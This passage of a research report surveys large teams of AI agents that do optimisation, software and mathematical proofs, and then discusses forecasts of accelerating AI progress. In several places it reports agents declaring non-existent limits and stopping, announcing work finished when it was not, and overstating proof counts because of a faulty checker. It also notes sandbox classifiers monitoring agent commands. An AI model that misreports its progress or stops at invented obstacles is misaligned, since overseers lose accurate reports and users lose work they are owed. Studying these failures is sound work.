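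A claim in CORAL works only if the other agents read it. In AutoScientists, and in the Equational Theories Project described earlier, software enforces the claim, so a worker can't miss it. Enforcement would probably have prevented the second duplication, but not if the agents had described the same idea in different words and queued it as two experiments.

The shared record also helped the CORAL agents recover a lost improvement. In another task, building a compiler for the programming language Lua, one agent added a feature for formatting numbers and wrote a note about it. A version without the feature later became the best program. The best program lacked the feature for 33 attempts, until a second agent read the old note and put it back, raising the score from 88.46 to 89.01. Two more agents then restored the same feature in their own programs, with no further gain. By the end of the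 run, the record held more than 300 notes, and no part of the system tracked which proven improvements the best program lacked.

### An advisor with very little to do

Zhang and colleagues brought back a lead agent, the Advisor, to avoid such duplication. It receives a summary of all the experiments so far and gives each worker a specific experiment. There are usually three workers. Each makes three attempts and sees only its assignment, its own program and the feedback on that program. Workers cannot read the full record or contact each other.

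None of these agents remembers anything between sessions. A control program stores the programs and results, and prepares fresh information for each agent whenever that agent starts. The Advisor therefore decides what to do next from the current evidence, without rereading its earlier reasoning.

This system had the best final result on all nine tasks in a comparison with CORAL and two other systems. One task was to speed up a program for a simulated processor, a test that Anthropic once gave to job applicants. The starting program takes 147,734 cycles. With a billion tokens per run, Zhang and colleagues' system reduced this to an average of 1,112 cycles over three runs. The best competing system averaged 1,276, and CORAL averaged 1,350.

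This management used very few resources. On the two tasks that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the Advisor used between 0.24% and 0.51% of all tokens and no more than 2.3% of the money. The coordinator in SwarmResearch, a competing system, used 8% to 11% of the tokens, even though it is instructed not to assign specific ideas. It uses so many mainly because it rereads its own long history.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of the assignments by saving the state of several runs and continuing each one with and without them. Without assignments, average progress over the next 100 million tokens was 11% and 46% lower at two points in the processor task, and 84% and 53% lower at two points in the libexpat task. In one libexpat run without assignments, the Advisor planned a different job for each of the three workers, but the control program withheld these plans. All three workers then wrote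 the same text-decoding feature, and none improved the score. The workers also duplicated this feature in the other two runs.

Workers did worse when they could read the full record and each other's programs. Zhang and colleagues allowed this for one complete run of the processor task, which ended at 1,336 cycles instead of about 1,112.

They also varied the number of workers while keeping the total number of tokens the same.

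| Workers | Final cycles on the processor task | Hours taken | Average hours for four software tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,109 | 98.1 | 62.1 |
| 3 | 1,112 | 39.0 | 22.6 |
| 7 | 1,113 | 18.3 | 14.4 |
| 15 | 1,107 | 14.8 | 8.5 |

Fifteen workers finished the processor task 6.6 times as fast as one, and the result was equally good. This is strong evidence that agents can share a single problem under one lead who manages them lightly, although going from seven workers to fifteen saved relatively little time. Quality varied more across the four software tasks, which included libexpat and the Lua compiler, and fifteen workers never had the best final score on any of them. Nearly all these figures come from single runs.

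### Sharing with and without roles

*AREAL-RSI* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways for four agents to speed up programs that run on graphics processors. The agents worked independently in the first, shared their findings in the second, and both shared findings and had specialised roles in the third. Agents with specialised roles still each worked on the whole problem, but each had a different approach to research, with its own background knowledge and procedures.

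The experiments used two AI models on each of four problems, giving eight cases. In one case, no arrangement solved the problem. In the other seven, sharing alone produced a faster final program than independent work five times and a slower one twice, taking 31% longer to run in the worst case. Sharing with roles produced the fastest program in all seven, by 1% to 34% compared with sharing alone.

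Both failures of sharing involved the weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents that read each other's findings may start to think alike, or apply a finding where it doesn't hold. Zhou and colleagues tried to prevent this by having a lead agent control what is shared. It can pass an unsolved problem to only one additional agent, so that the whole team doesn't pursue the same uncertain explanation, but it can send a supported solution to every agent that might need it.

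The comparison provides limited evidence because Zhou and colleagues did not repeat the runs or give the three arrangements equal computing power. They also did not test roles without sharing, so the roles might have helped just as much on their own.

### When the history gets in the way

Agents can get stuck even if they never duplicate each other's work. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent, four agents working separately, and a team of four that could see one another's programs and scores. Each setup had the same amount of money to spend. Three times during each team run, the system made the team "forget" by deleting every agent's conversation and all the stored programs except the best one. Four new agents then continued from that program.

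The table shows the average of three runs on a programming contest, the same simulated processor, a puzzle about moving around a grid, and Karpathy's language-model task.

| Task | One agent | Four separate agents | Team that forgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contest (thousands of points) | 795 | 964 | 1,103 |
| Processor cycles (lower is better) | 1,426 | 1,220 | 1,097 |
| Grid puzzle (points) | 64.0 | 70.2 | 80.8 |
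| Language-model training (lower is better) | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.961 |

Four separate agents, each with only a quarter of the budget, beat one agent on three of the tasks and matched it on language-model training. Agents that communicated still stalled. When Tan and colleagues gave each agent in a stalled communicating team 30 more attempts at the programming contest, the team's score rose by only 1.4%. Clearing the team's history first raised the gain to 9.2% and made the attempts cost about 40% less, because the agents no longer had to reread long conversations. Clearing the history also increased a single agent's gain, from 1.6% to 4.5%.

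The agents seem to have become too cautious as their histories grew. In the contest, they began by changing around 100 lines of code at a time, but after a few dollars' worth of work the single agent was changing only a few. On the processor task, 532 of the single agents' 763 turns produced no new program. In almost all of these, the agent declared that it had reached a limit and stopped. One agent gave up at 1,710 cycles, while the best team got down to 1,077. Zhang and colleagues saw the same thing in a CORAL run, where the last improvement came after 231 million tokens and the agents used another 770 million without improving on it.

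Deleting the record seems to conflict with the approach in AutoScientists, which preserves every dead end. Tan and colleagues argue that the best program already contains most of what the agents have learned. This is often true, but in the Lua case, forgetting at the wrong moment would have lost the formatting feature. Zhang and colleagues instead keep the whole record but show each agent only a small part of it. That seems safer for long projects, although nobody has compared the two designs directly.

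The two designs reached similar results on the processor task, 1,097 and 1,112 cycles, although they used different models and budgets. One team had an advisor that assigned every experiment, and the other had no lead. Limiting what the agents read may therefore matter at least as much as whether anyone directs them.

### Research without a score

All these systems depend on a program that scores each attempt quickly. The score determines which version the agents build on, which ideas count as dead ends and when a team has stalled. But it can leave out something important. The agents in AutoScientists were trying to improve only the correlation between predicted and measured effects. On a set of 217 protein experiments, the method they discovered raised the average correlation from 0.657 to 0.700 but slightly increased the average size of the errors.

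Many research questions have no such score. Zhang and colleagues note that they did not test vague goals or goals that take a long time to evaluate. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes giving agents this kind of work. The two Purdue University researchers chose areas such as optimisation theory and thermodynamics, provided papers and software but no scientific ideas, and told the agents to make correct and useful progress without stopping. The agents chose the problems, and a fresh agent with no memory of the work had to review every result.

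Gusev and Bernal Neira had built several generations of tools to manage research agents. They concluded that this structure had mostly hindered the agents, which kept stopping to wait for approval. Their final method had no approval steps and no fixed workflow. Over a few weeks, thousands of agents, many of them started by other agents, ran on one machine with subscriptions costing $800 a month. The agents produced material for 45 possible papers, including 22 complete drafts, and proposals for eight programmes of laboratory experiments.

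Gusev and Bernal Neira did not run a controlled comparison between the swarm and a single agent, so they cannot tell how much the number of agents helped. They had checked only part of the swarm's output and found no major scientific error in it. They estimate that a full review would take one person more than seven months, at three working days for each paper or proposal.

In one case, the lack of a reliable score led agents to overstate their results. The agents built software to prove limits on the best possible solutions to optimisation problems, together with a program to check the proofs. They first reported proven limits for 269 of 289 standard problems. Before any person had looked at the work, another agent found that the checking program had accepted invalid steps. After the agents repaired it, only 188 of the old proofs passed, and a new attempt brought the total to 203. An error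 in a shared checker affects every agent that relies on it, just as a lucky score does in AutoScientists.

Adding reviewers helps only a little if they miss the same errors. Gusev and Bernal Neira, who had models from two companies check each other's work, cite a test in which nine AI judges were only about as useful as two independent ones. They also estimate that turning results into papers, with five fresh reviewers at every stage, took more tokens than obtaining the results. If that is right, a swarm without a score can spend more than half of its effort on writing and review, compared with well under 1% for the Advisor in Zhang and colleagues' system.

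Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest that experts check a random sample of the results that agents have accepted. If 5% of the results were wrong, a sample of 60 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). Experts who find no errors in 60 results can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 5% are wrong, whether the agents have accepted 1,000 results or 100,000. Human checking does not have to grow with the number of agents, as long as the laboratory can tolerate a few undetected errors.

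Sampling can show how often the agents are wrong, but not which correct results are worth pursuing. In the Purdue experiment, the agents ranked their own topics, and people used the rankings to choose which topics the agents should write up.

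## Software and mathematics produced by large teams of agents

The largest teams of agents to work on a single problem have written software or proved theorems, because a computer can check much of this work. Most accounts of these projects come from the companies that ran them, which have good reasons to publicise successes.

### Twenty agents and one file

In January 2026 Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, described an attempt to have agents write a web browser from scratch. A single agent had soon lost track of its work and kept declaring success too early. Cursor then let a group of agents organise themselves. Wilson Lin writes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that all the agents had equal rank and used one shared file to see what the others were doing, claim a task and report progress. An agent had to lock the file before editing it, to prevent simultaneous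 edits.

Agents held the lock on the shared file for too long, forgot to release it, or edited the file without it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. By Amdahl's formula, 20 workers are three times as fast as one when about 30% of the work has to be done in sequence. The share for writing a browser may be much lower, since much of the waiting was for access to the file.

Cursor next replaced the lock with a version check like the one on the queues in AutoScientists. This reduced the waiting, but the agents chose small, safe changes and avoided difficult tasks, so no agent took responsibility for making a large part of the browser work.

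The company therefore separated planning from programming, which took several attempts. In one version, a planner wrote the whole plan in advance, an "executor" agent made sure that workers carried it out, and a judge decided whether another round was needed. The slowest worker held up each round, and the plan could not be changed to deal with new problems until the next round. In another version, the executor also did the planning. It had so many duties that it sometimes paused for no reason, did the programming itself, or announced that the project was finished when it wasn't.

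Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the design Cursor settled on. A root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can hand part of the project to a subplanner, which can create subplanners of its own. Each worker takes one task, completes it on its own copy of the code without contacting other workers, and sends a single report to the planner that requested the task. The report includes any concerns and unexpected findings, so the planner can change its plans.

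This is a hierarchy, but the proportion of planners need not rise as the team grows. If each planner can direct 20 others, 400 workers need 21 planners and 8,000 workers need 421. In both cases about one agent in 20 is a planner, although the larger team has one more layer. These figures are illustrative, since Lin does not report the number of planners.

Cursor also removed some management, an "integrator" agent that checked and combined everyone's changes, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. At its peak the final system made about 1,000 changes an hour, so a single integrator would have had to handle one every 3.6 seconds.

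It also stopped requiring every change to leave the whole program free of errors. Under that rule, one small mistake could halt the project, because many agents would abandon their own tasks to fix it and get in each other's way. Without the rule, errors appeared constantly, but other agents soon fixed them. Suppose 5% of 1,000 changes an hour introduce an error and each error lasts half an hour. The program then contains about 25 errors at any time, and that number stays steady unless errors appear faster or last longer. Lin suggests a final clean-up before anyone uses the program.

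The structure of the code also affected how fast the agents worked. Hundreds of them shared one machine, and each had to compile the program, or translate it into instructions for the processor. Reading and writing the compiled files overloaded the disk. In a later run, the agents divided the browser into many self-contained packages. They then spent far less time waiting for compilation, and the system worked several times as fast. Parnas had recommended dividing programs so that people need to know less about each other's work. Here, a better division also reduced the load on the machine.

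The agents ran for about a week without human intervention and wrote more than a million lines of code. This shows that hundreds of agents can work on one program at once, but it is much weaker evidence that they worked efficiently. Cursor did not intend people to use the browser, and Lin measured the system's speed by tokens and code changes, which can both increase without the browser getting much better. He wanted to learn whether ten times as much computing power would produce ten times as much useful progress, but he does not compare how many features teams of different sizes finished.

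People also had to correct the goals. When the instructions said only to implement web standards, agents spent time on obscure features that few websites use. An early version's architecture could not grow into a full browser, and Lin blames his own specification for this. A mistake in the instructions wastes more work when the team is larger.

### Sixteen agents and one bug

A month later, Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described a project at Anthropic that used much less management. Sixteen agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler for the programming language C in two weeks. The work used 140 million output tokens and cost just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working version of Linux, although on ordinary PCs it relies on an existing compiler for one step.

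No agent was in charge. Each agent claimed a task by adding a small text file named after the task to the project. If two agents tried to claim the same task, Git forced the second to choose another. Otherwise, agents could communicate only through the code and notes they left in the project.

This resembles the arrangement that had failed at Cursor, but Cursor's agents all needed the same file, whereas each task in the compiler project had its own claim, which blocked only agents that wanted the same task. The compiler agents also started with a better list of tasks, because programmers have written large collections of tests for C compilers, and each failed test gave an agent a separate problem to solve. Nobody had to plan the work or get an agent to take a difficult part. These differences probably explain much of the contrast in results, but the projects also used different models and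 had different aims.

Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program. Progress stopped when they moved on to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Compiling it was a single task, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one. They all ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes.

Carlini used GCC, an established compiler, to make the task divisible. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the selected files were not causing the problem. If it failed, the agent could switch some of them back to GCC to narrow down the cause. Halving the selection each time finds one faulty file among 1,024 in ten steps. Each agent had a different selection, so the agents found different bugs and could fix them at the same time.

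Some bugs appeared only when the agents' compiler handled two particular files together, and finding them took further tests on pairs of files. In Simon's terms, the kernel was only nearly decomposable for the purpose of finding bugs.

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. Agents can waste hours running tests because they have little sense of time, so he added an option to run a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent's sample stayed the same between runs, so the agent could see whether its own changes had broken anything. Samples differed between agents and together covered all the tests. He also gave some agents special jobs, such as merging duplicate code or writing documentation.

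More agents would probably not have removed the compiler's remaining faults. The programs it produced ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all its optimisations turned off. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones. The agents also couldn't write a usable version of the part of the compiler needed to start Linux on ordinary PCs, because the code it produced took up more than 60 kilobytes and the limit was 32. Carlini concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model, Claude Opus 4.6.

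### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Mathematical proofs can be checked more completely than software. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. It was 129 pages long, and like most proofs, it left out steps that experts could fill in. To formalise it in Lean, somebody has to write down every step, including those in the earlier mathematics it relies on. Mathematicians had expected this to take years.

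Dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete formal proof in 11 days in August 2026, and Anthropic published it in September. The agents used about 6 billion output tokens and wrote 13 million lines of Lean. People wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally suggested priorities, such as finishing a particular theorem soon.

The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic, designed with colleagues at Columbia University. Prove2Me stores a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it. Any agent can split a statement into smaller ones, and others can look up which unproved statements are ready for work. A plain-English description of each statement helps agents find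 and reuse earlier results.

The graph also let agents avoid much of the waiting that a long chain of reasoning usually involves. Suppose theorem A follows from B and C. An agent can prove this implication, and Lean can check it, before anyone has proved B or C. Two other agents can work on B and C at the same time. Agents therefore don't have to prove the steps of a long argument in order, provided they can write down the intermediate statements in advance. On the last day, the proofs of two of the deepest parts of the argument and of Fermat's Last Theorem itself became complete within the same minute, because nearly everything else was already done.

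The danger is that B may be false. Lean never accepts a proof of a false statement, but it does accept a proof that A follows from one, and that proof may be useless. So other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the project, describes several mistakes these agents caught. On the last morning, one reviewer approved a false statement after arguing that a certain case would work. Another agent calculated that case and found a counterexample before anyone had built on the statement.

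The agents were poor at predicting how long the work would take. On the fifth morning, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major theorem by Barry Mazur, but they finished the part they needed that evening. Another step they had expected to take weeks took two hours and 16 minutes, mainly because an agent had already solved the difficult part for a different purpose. A manager who used these predictions to assign workers would have made bad decisions. On Prove2Me, agents could instead move to the next available statement whenever they finished one.

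The agents duplicated a lot because they worked separately. In an assessment that Anthropic published with the timeline, Claude found that about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeated a statement in another file word for word. About a fifth of all lines in these files were exact copies, and one basic lemma, or supporting result, appeared in more than 300 files. Working this way spared the agents some coordination but made the proof hard to maintain. When Anthropic later moved it to newer versions of Lean and the library it uses, 5,672 of the 29,511 main proof files needed individual repairs.

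### The same theorem with 1,000 agents

In November Anthropic repeated the task with a much larger team and without Prove2Me. Martin (2026) calls this run a "toy experiment" in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic told one lead agent to divide the problem and assign the parts, and told 999 helpers to expect work from the lead and ask it about anything unclear. The team finished in 28.7 hours.

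The second team started from a different point than the first. Anthropic gave it a list of 60 statements (the final theorem and 59 intermediate milestones), the definitions they used, a one-sentence sketch of the route to the proof, and 47 proved lemmas from the earlier project. The agents still had to find their own way from one milestone to the next, but they did not have to choose the milestones.

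| | August project | November project |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens, with no overall lead described | 1 lead and 999 helpers |
| Model | Roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Starting material | Statement of the theorem and public Lean libraries | 60 statements with definitions, a one-sentence sketch, 47 proved lemmas and the main Lean library |
| Shared record | Graph of statements on Prove2Me | General-purpose database and Git |
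| Human direction | Occasional comments on priorities | None during the run |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |

The second team finished about nine times as fast as the first. It wrote about three times as many tokens an hour (about 70 million, compared with 23 million) and needed only a third as many in total.

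A larger team can directly explain only the threefold increase in tokens per hour. The November team also needed fewer tokens in total. This may be due to the better model, the list of milestones, the 47 lemmas or less duplicated work, but one run is not enough to tell which. If the earlier team had 50 agents, the November team had 20 times as many but wrote only three times as many tokens per hour. Some of the November agents must then have spent much of the time waiting, reading or checking proofs, unless the earlier model wrote faster.

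Speed was still very valuable here, and it did not make the project expensive. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the new model at $40 per million output tokens. At that price, 2 billion output tokens would cost about $80,000, not counting the text the agents read.

The lead had more helpers than it could supervise closely. If it had divided the 28.7 hours equally among them, each would have received 103 seconds of its attention. Much of the coordination must therefore have happened without the lead, and the helpers did use the shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. The database could process changes from 1,000 agents without letting them interfere with each other. Each agent also had its own branch of the code, and an automatic grader checked the proofs submitted to the main branch.

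This was light management by the measures in the first section, with two roles and one layer above the workers. Martin says the agents received no other guidance on how to organise themselves. The system did send the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining, which encouraged it to keep going. The software therefore took over a small part of management, since managers also spend time on deadlines and morale.

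Anthropic had earlier run 100 agents on one shared machine, but had to stop or restart more than half of those runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Those failures are therefore weak evidence about how well 100 agents can cooperate. For the larger team, Anthropic gave each agent a separate virtual machine.

### Ten thousand agents and a problem about fluids

Both Fermat projects translated a known proof, but the agents that OpenAI assigned to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 had to find a new one. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow always stays smooth, or whether part of the fluid can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call a singularity. The agents proved that a singularity can form.

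Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a method for building singularities before the agents began. The method adds up an infinite sequence of flows, each well behaved on its own. Their examples needed an outside force on the fluid, and when they combined the flows, this force was no longer smooth enough for the prize problem. The remaining task was to build a similar sequence with a smooth force. The agents therefore had a promising approach with a known gap, although closing the gap was still a major discovery.

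OpenAI had groups of agents of different sizes working on variants of Navier–Stokes and of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, in addition to its groups for the other Millennium Prize Problems. Nearly 100 agents found a singularity in the Euler equations after about 50 hours. OpenAI then put about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes, and they had a proof about 88 hours after it launched its first agents. Another model took 17 more hours to formalise the proof and check it in Lean.

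Starting with small groups on related problems resembles von Hippel's advice to divide a novel project as its parts become clear. The company could see where its agents were making progress before it committed most of them to one problem. Quanta Magazine's account does not explain how the 10,000 agents then divided the problem or combined partial results into one proof, so we can't tell whether they had many layers of lead agents or almost none.

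OpenAI counted 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens for the Navier–Stokes result. Each agent averaged 270 messages and 13 million tokens, or one message for every 48,000 tokens, so the agents evidently did a lot of work between messages.

The total number of messages does not show how closely connected the agents were. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs. If each message went to only one agent, at most 5.4% of those pairs could have been in direct contact. But agents may also have posted messages to whole groups, and if each message reached 19 others, there would have been enough messages to connect every pair at least once.

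The agents probably did not all read every message. If messages averaged 100 tokens, they would total 270 million tokens, about 20 times as many as each agent wrote. For every agent to read them all, the team would have had to read 2.7 trillion tokens. Unless the messages were extremely short, some system of groups, summaries or searches must have limited what each agent saw.

The whole effort used about 300 billion output tokens and 4.9 million messages. Problems other than Navier–Stokes, including the successful work on Euler, accounted for 57% of the tokens and 45% of the messages. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated that the computing cost several million dollars.

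The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on closely related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, questioned whether OpenAI had benefited from their unpublished work. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that OpenAI denied accessing the work but could not rule out an indirect influence through training data.

### One agent per problem

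In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results on open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), the company said that almost every result came from a single agent given a single prompt, so the agents worked in parallel on separate problems.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and had results for 372 of them, or about 9%. The model fully solved 63% of those 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. Each result took about three hours of computing on average, which they very roughly estimate at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000.

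If the failed attempts used as many tokens as the successful ones, all 4,000 attempts together used between 4 billion and 80 billion tokens, less than the 130 billion used on Navier–Stokes alone. With 4,000 agents working at once, the whole collection could have been ready in about three hours. This required hardly any coordination, because OpenAI only needed a list of problems and a way to sort the answers.

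The Navier–Stokes team may still have been worthwhile, because it had to solve one particular problem, whereas the company could choose the 372 results after seeing which attempts had worked. Single agents produced nothing worth releasing for about nine in ten of the problems on the list. A laboratory that needs an answer to one of those has to wait for a better model, work on the problem for longer, or try a larger team.

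The problems were also not all separate. One result answers a famous question about whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions. Its proof depends on two other new results in the collection and fails if either is wrong. At least one major result, about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took much more than three hours of computing.

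### No smaller teams for comparison

None of these projects shows how much the extra agents helped. To find out, OpenAI would also have to give the Navier–Stokes problem to teams of 100 and 1,000 agents, with the same model and starting information, and preferably several times each. Anthropic could do the same with its 60 statements. A single agent running for longer would also be a useful comparison, because a company might care more about cost than speed.

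Without such runs, very different explanations fit the same facts. Navier–Stokes may have needed thousands of agents because the successful approach was one of thousands worth trying. A hundred agents might have found the same proof a day later, or the new model may have been so good that a small group would have been just as fast. The 372 results make the last explanation harder to dismiss, since a single agent solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

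The Euler and Navier–Stokes results aren't a fair comparison either. The Navier–Stokes team had 100 times as many agents, but it worked on a different problem and may have been able to use ideas from the Euler proof. Buckmaster and Alpöge's work is also not a fair comparison. They spent almost a year on related problems with AI help and had a formally checked proof for the Euler equations in August 2026, before OpenAI started, but they used older models for most of that time and their exact result was different.

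Unreported failures could make large teams look better than they are. If a company tries large teams on 20 projects and publishes only the two that succeed, readers see a success rate of 100% instead of 10%. The accounts do mention some failures. Lin describes several designs that didn't work, Anthropic says its first Fermat attempts failed, and OpenAI disclosed that it had tried every open Millennium Prize Problem. But nobody outside these companies knows how many other large teams they ran.

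### Checks in place of supervisors

All the mathematical projects relied on Lean to check proofs, which would otherwise require many careful supervisors. The Fermat proof contains 29,511 main theorems. If each had a 99.99% chance of being correct, the chance that all were correct would be 0.9999²⁹⁵¹¹, or about 5%. A mathematician would expect about three errors and would have to search millions of lines to find them.

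Lean keeps this risk from accumulating, so agents can build on each other's theorems as safely as the volunteers in the Equational Theories Project did. If an agent submits an invalid proof, Lean rejects it and nobody else has to deal with it. Without such a check, a lead has to find errors before they spread, as the tests of error amplification in teams showed.

Automatic checks also reduce arguments about whether a task is finished. A worker asked to prove a statement can stop when Lean accepts the proof, but a worker asked to investigate an idea may need a supervisor to decide when to stop, and supervisors may disagree.

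Checking each part is not quite enough, because the parts also have to fit together. Prove2Me compared each proof only with the statements directly below it in the graph. So after the final theorem was marked as proved, the team recompiled every theorem outside the platform and then built the entire proof as one project. Two independent programs also checked the result, and one confirmed that the final statement was exactly the intended theorem, with no hidden assumptions. A complete build takes about six hours on 96 processor cores. By comparison, several mathematicians spent two months examining Wiles's original proof before one of them found a serious gap, which took Wiles a year to repair.

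Somebody still has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, which fits on one line, but harder for a theorem about fluids that uses many technical definitions. When Leech and colleagues wrote about the 372 results four days after their release, only 42% had complete Lean proofs, and nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

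Lean also can't show whether a proof is useful or understandable. Buckmaster described one of his own AI-assisted papers as "AI slop" and apologised for it. Claude judged that people couldn't read the first Fermat proof as mathematics and that most of it was unsuitable for the public library it was built on. Mathematicians may need months to find out which of the 372 results contain new ideas. More agents could worsen this problem by producing proofs faster than people can read them.

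Tests give software weaker protection. A compiler can pass every test and still fail on a program the tests didn't include. Carlini warned that the test has to be nearly perfect, or agents will solve the wrong problem. Cursor's agents wrote browser code that wasted memory or froze, faults that a person would notice but the agents didn't always. Lin had to add explicit time limits before the agents paid enough attention to speed. In each case, a person first had to notice what the existing checks had missed.

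Checking the result also doesn't replace checking the agents' actions. In the November Fermat project, the agents had no internet access, an automatic classifier examined every command and file edit before it ran, and another system reviewed their actions afterwards. A correct proof would not have shown whether an agent had tried to get around these restrictions.

Most experimental research has no automatic checker like Lean. In the battery project described earlier, software could confirm that the agents' analysis runs and that their graphs match their data, but it could not detect that a faulty sensor had recorded the wrong temperature for three months, or that the additive seemed to help only because one group had made its batteries more carefully. The laboratory might have to repeat the experiment to find such errors, and until it did, every agent that built on the result would be relying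 on an unverified claim.

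## What limits on parallel work mean for forecasts of AI progress

AI research suits large teams of agents better than battery research does. Most of it happens on computers, and a program can score many of the results. Unusually, a discovery can also make room for more researchers. If agents find a way to run the same model on half the computing power, their company can run twice as many agents on the chips it already owns, and they can all look for the next improvement. Many forecasts of very fast AI progress depend on this loop, and therefore on how much the extra agents achieve by working in parallel.

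The number of AI researchers could be very large. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. A model writes about 500,000 tokens on a research task of up to eight hours, so this equals the daily work of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction. They also assume that agents as good as top researchers would cost no more to run than today's agents. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective computing power, which counts better software as well as more chips, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a company could run 18 times as many agents for roughly the same cost after little more than a year.

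Suppose a company replaces 2,000 researchers with 20 million equally able agents. By Jones's equation, progress would at first be 10,000 times as fast if λ is 1, about 630 times if it is 0.7, and 40 times if it is 0.4. The forecasts also address whether progress would keep accelerating after this jump.

### Returns to research effort

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) to show how progress can slow even as the number of AI researchers grows. A company starts with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Its first two papers, which take two months, double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need 4.5 months. Each doubling takes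 longer because the number of papers needed triples while the number of researchers only doubles.

Now suppose each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on. These times add up to 8 months, so the model predicts infinite progress by then. Physical limits would prevent that, but progress could become very fast before it reached them.

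Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. In the first example r is 0.63, and in the second it is 1.71. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

The parallelization penalty is part of r. In Jones's equation, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to L^λ · A^φ. If A stands for the quality of AI software, and the number of AI researchers L is proportional to A, the growth rate of A is proportional to

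A^(λ − (1 − φ))

This rises as software improves only if λ is greater than 1 − φ, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The condition is therefore r > 1, where

r = λ / (1 − φ)

When research effort and software quality have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. Economists can therefore estimate r without knowing λ. For the whole American economy, the growth rates in the section on duplicated work give an r of 0.27. Eth and Davidson collected much higher estimates for software.

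| Area | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error from less data | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is a very rough comparison of the median improvement in algorithms, 28% a year, with growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Eth and Davidson give most weight to the estimate for computer vision, whose 90% interval runs from 0.8 to 2.4. They raised their overall estimate to between 1 and 4 because the data leave out new abilities and improvements made after a model's main training. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2, a range that includes both acceleration and slowdown, because a company with a fixed number of chips can't keep increasing the size and number of its experiments.

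Software progress could be rapid at first even if it is slowing down. If the first doubling takes 30 days and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in less than a year. If r is 3, those four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Eth and Davidson ignore duplicated work in these examples, which amounts to setting λ at 1.

### The same r with a different λ

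A forecast also needs λ itself, because r determines only whether progress accelerates. Each doubling of software takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last, so for a given r, a lower λ makes the acceleration gentler.

Chan and colleagues use estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research, with central values of r ranging from 1.2 to 1.9. On average, λ is 1.40 and 1 − φ is 1.01. They calculate that if software initially takes 4.5 months to double, progress becomes ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

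However, a λ of 1.40 means that researchers become more productive as others join them. That doesn't fit well with the agents in earlier sections that built the same features and repeated each other's experiments. The table lowers λ but keeps r at 1.39, the ratio of the two averages. Fitting the same history with a lower λ requires assuming that the difficulty of finding new ideas rises more slowly.

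| λ | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Improvement in software by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 76% | 1.4 years | 370-fold |
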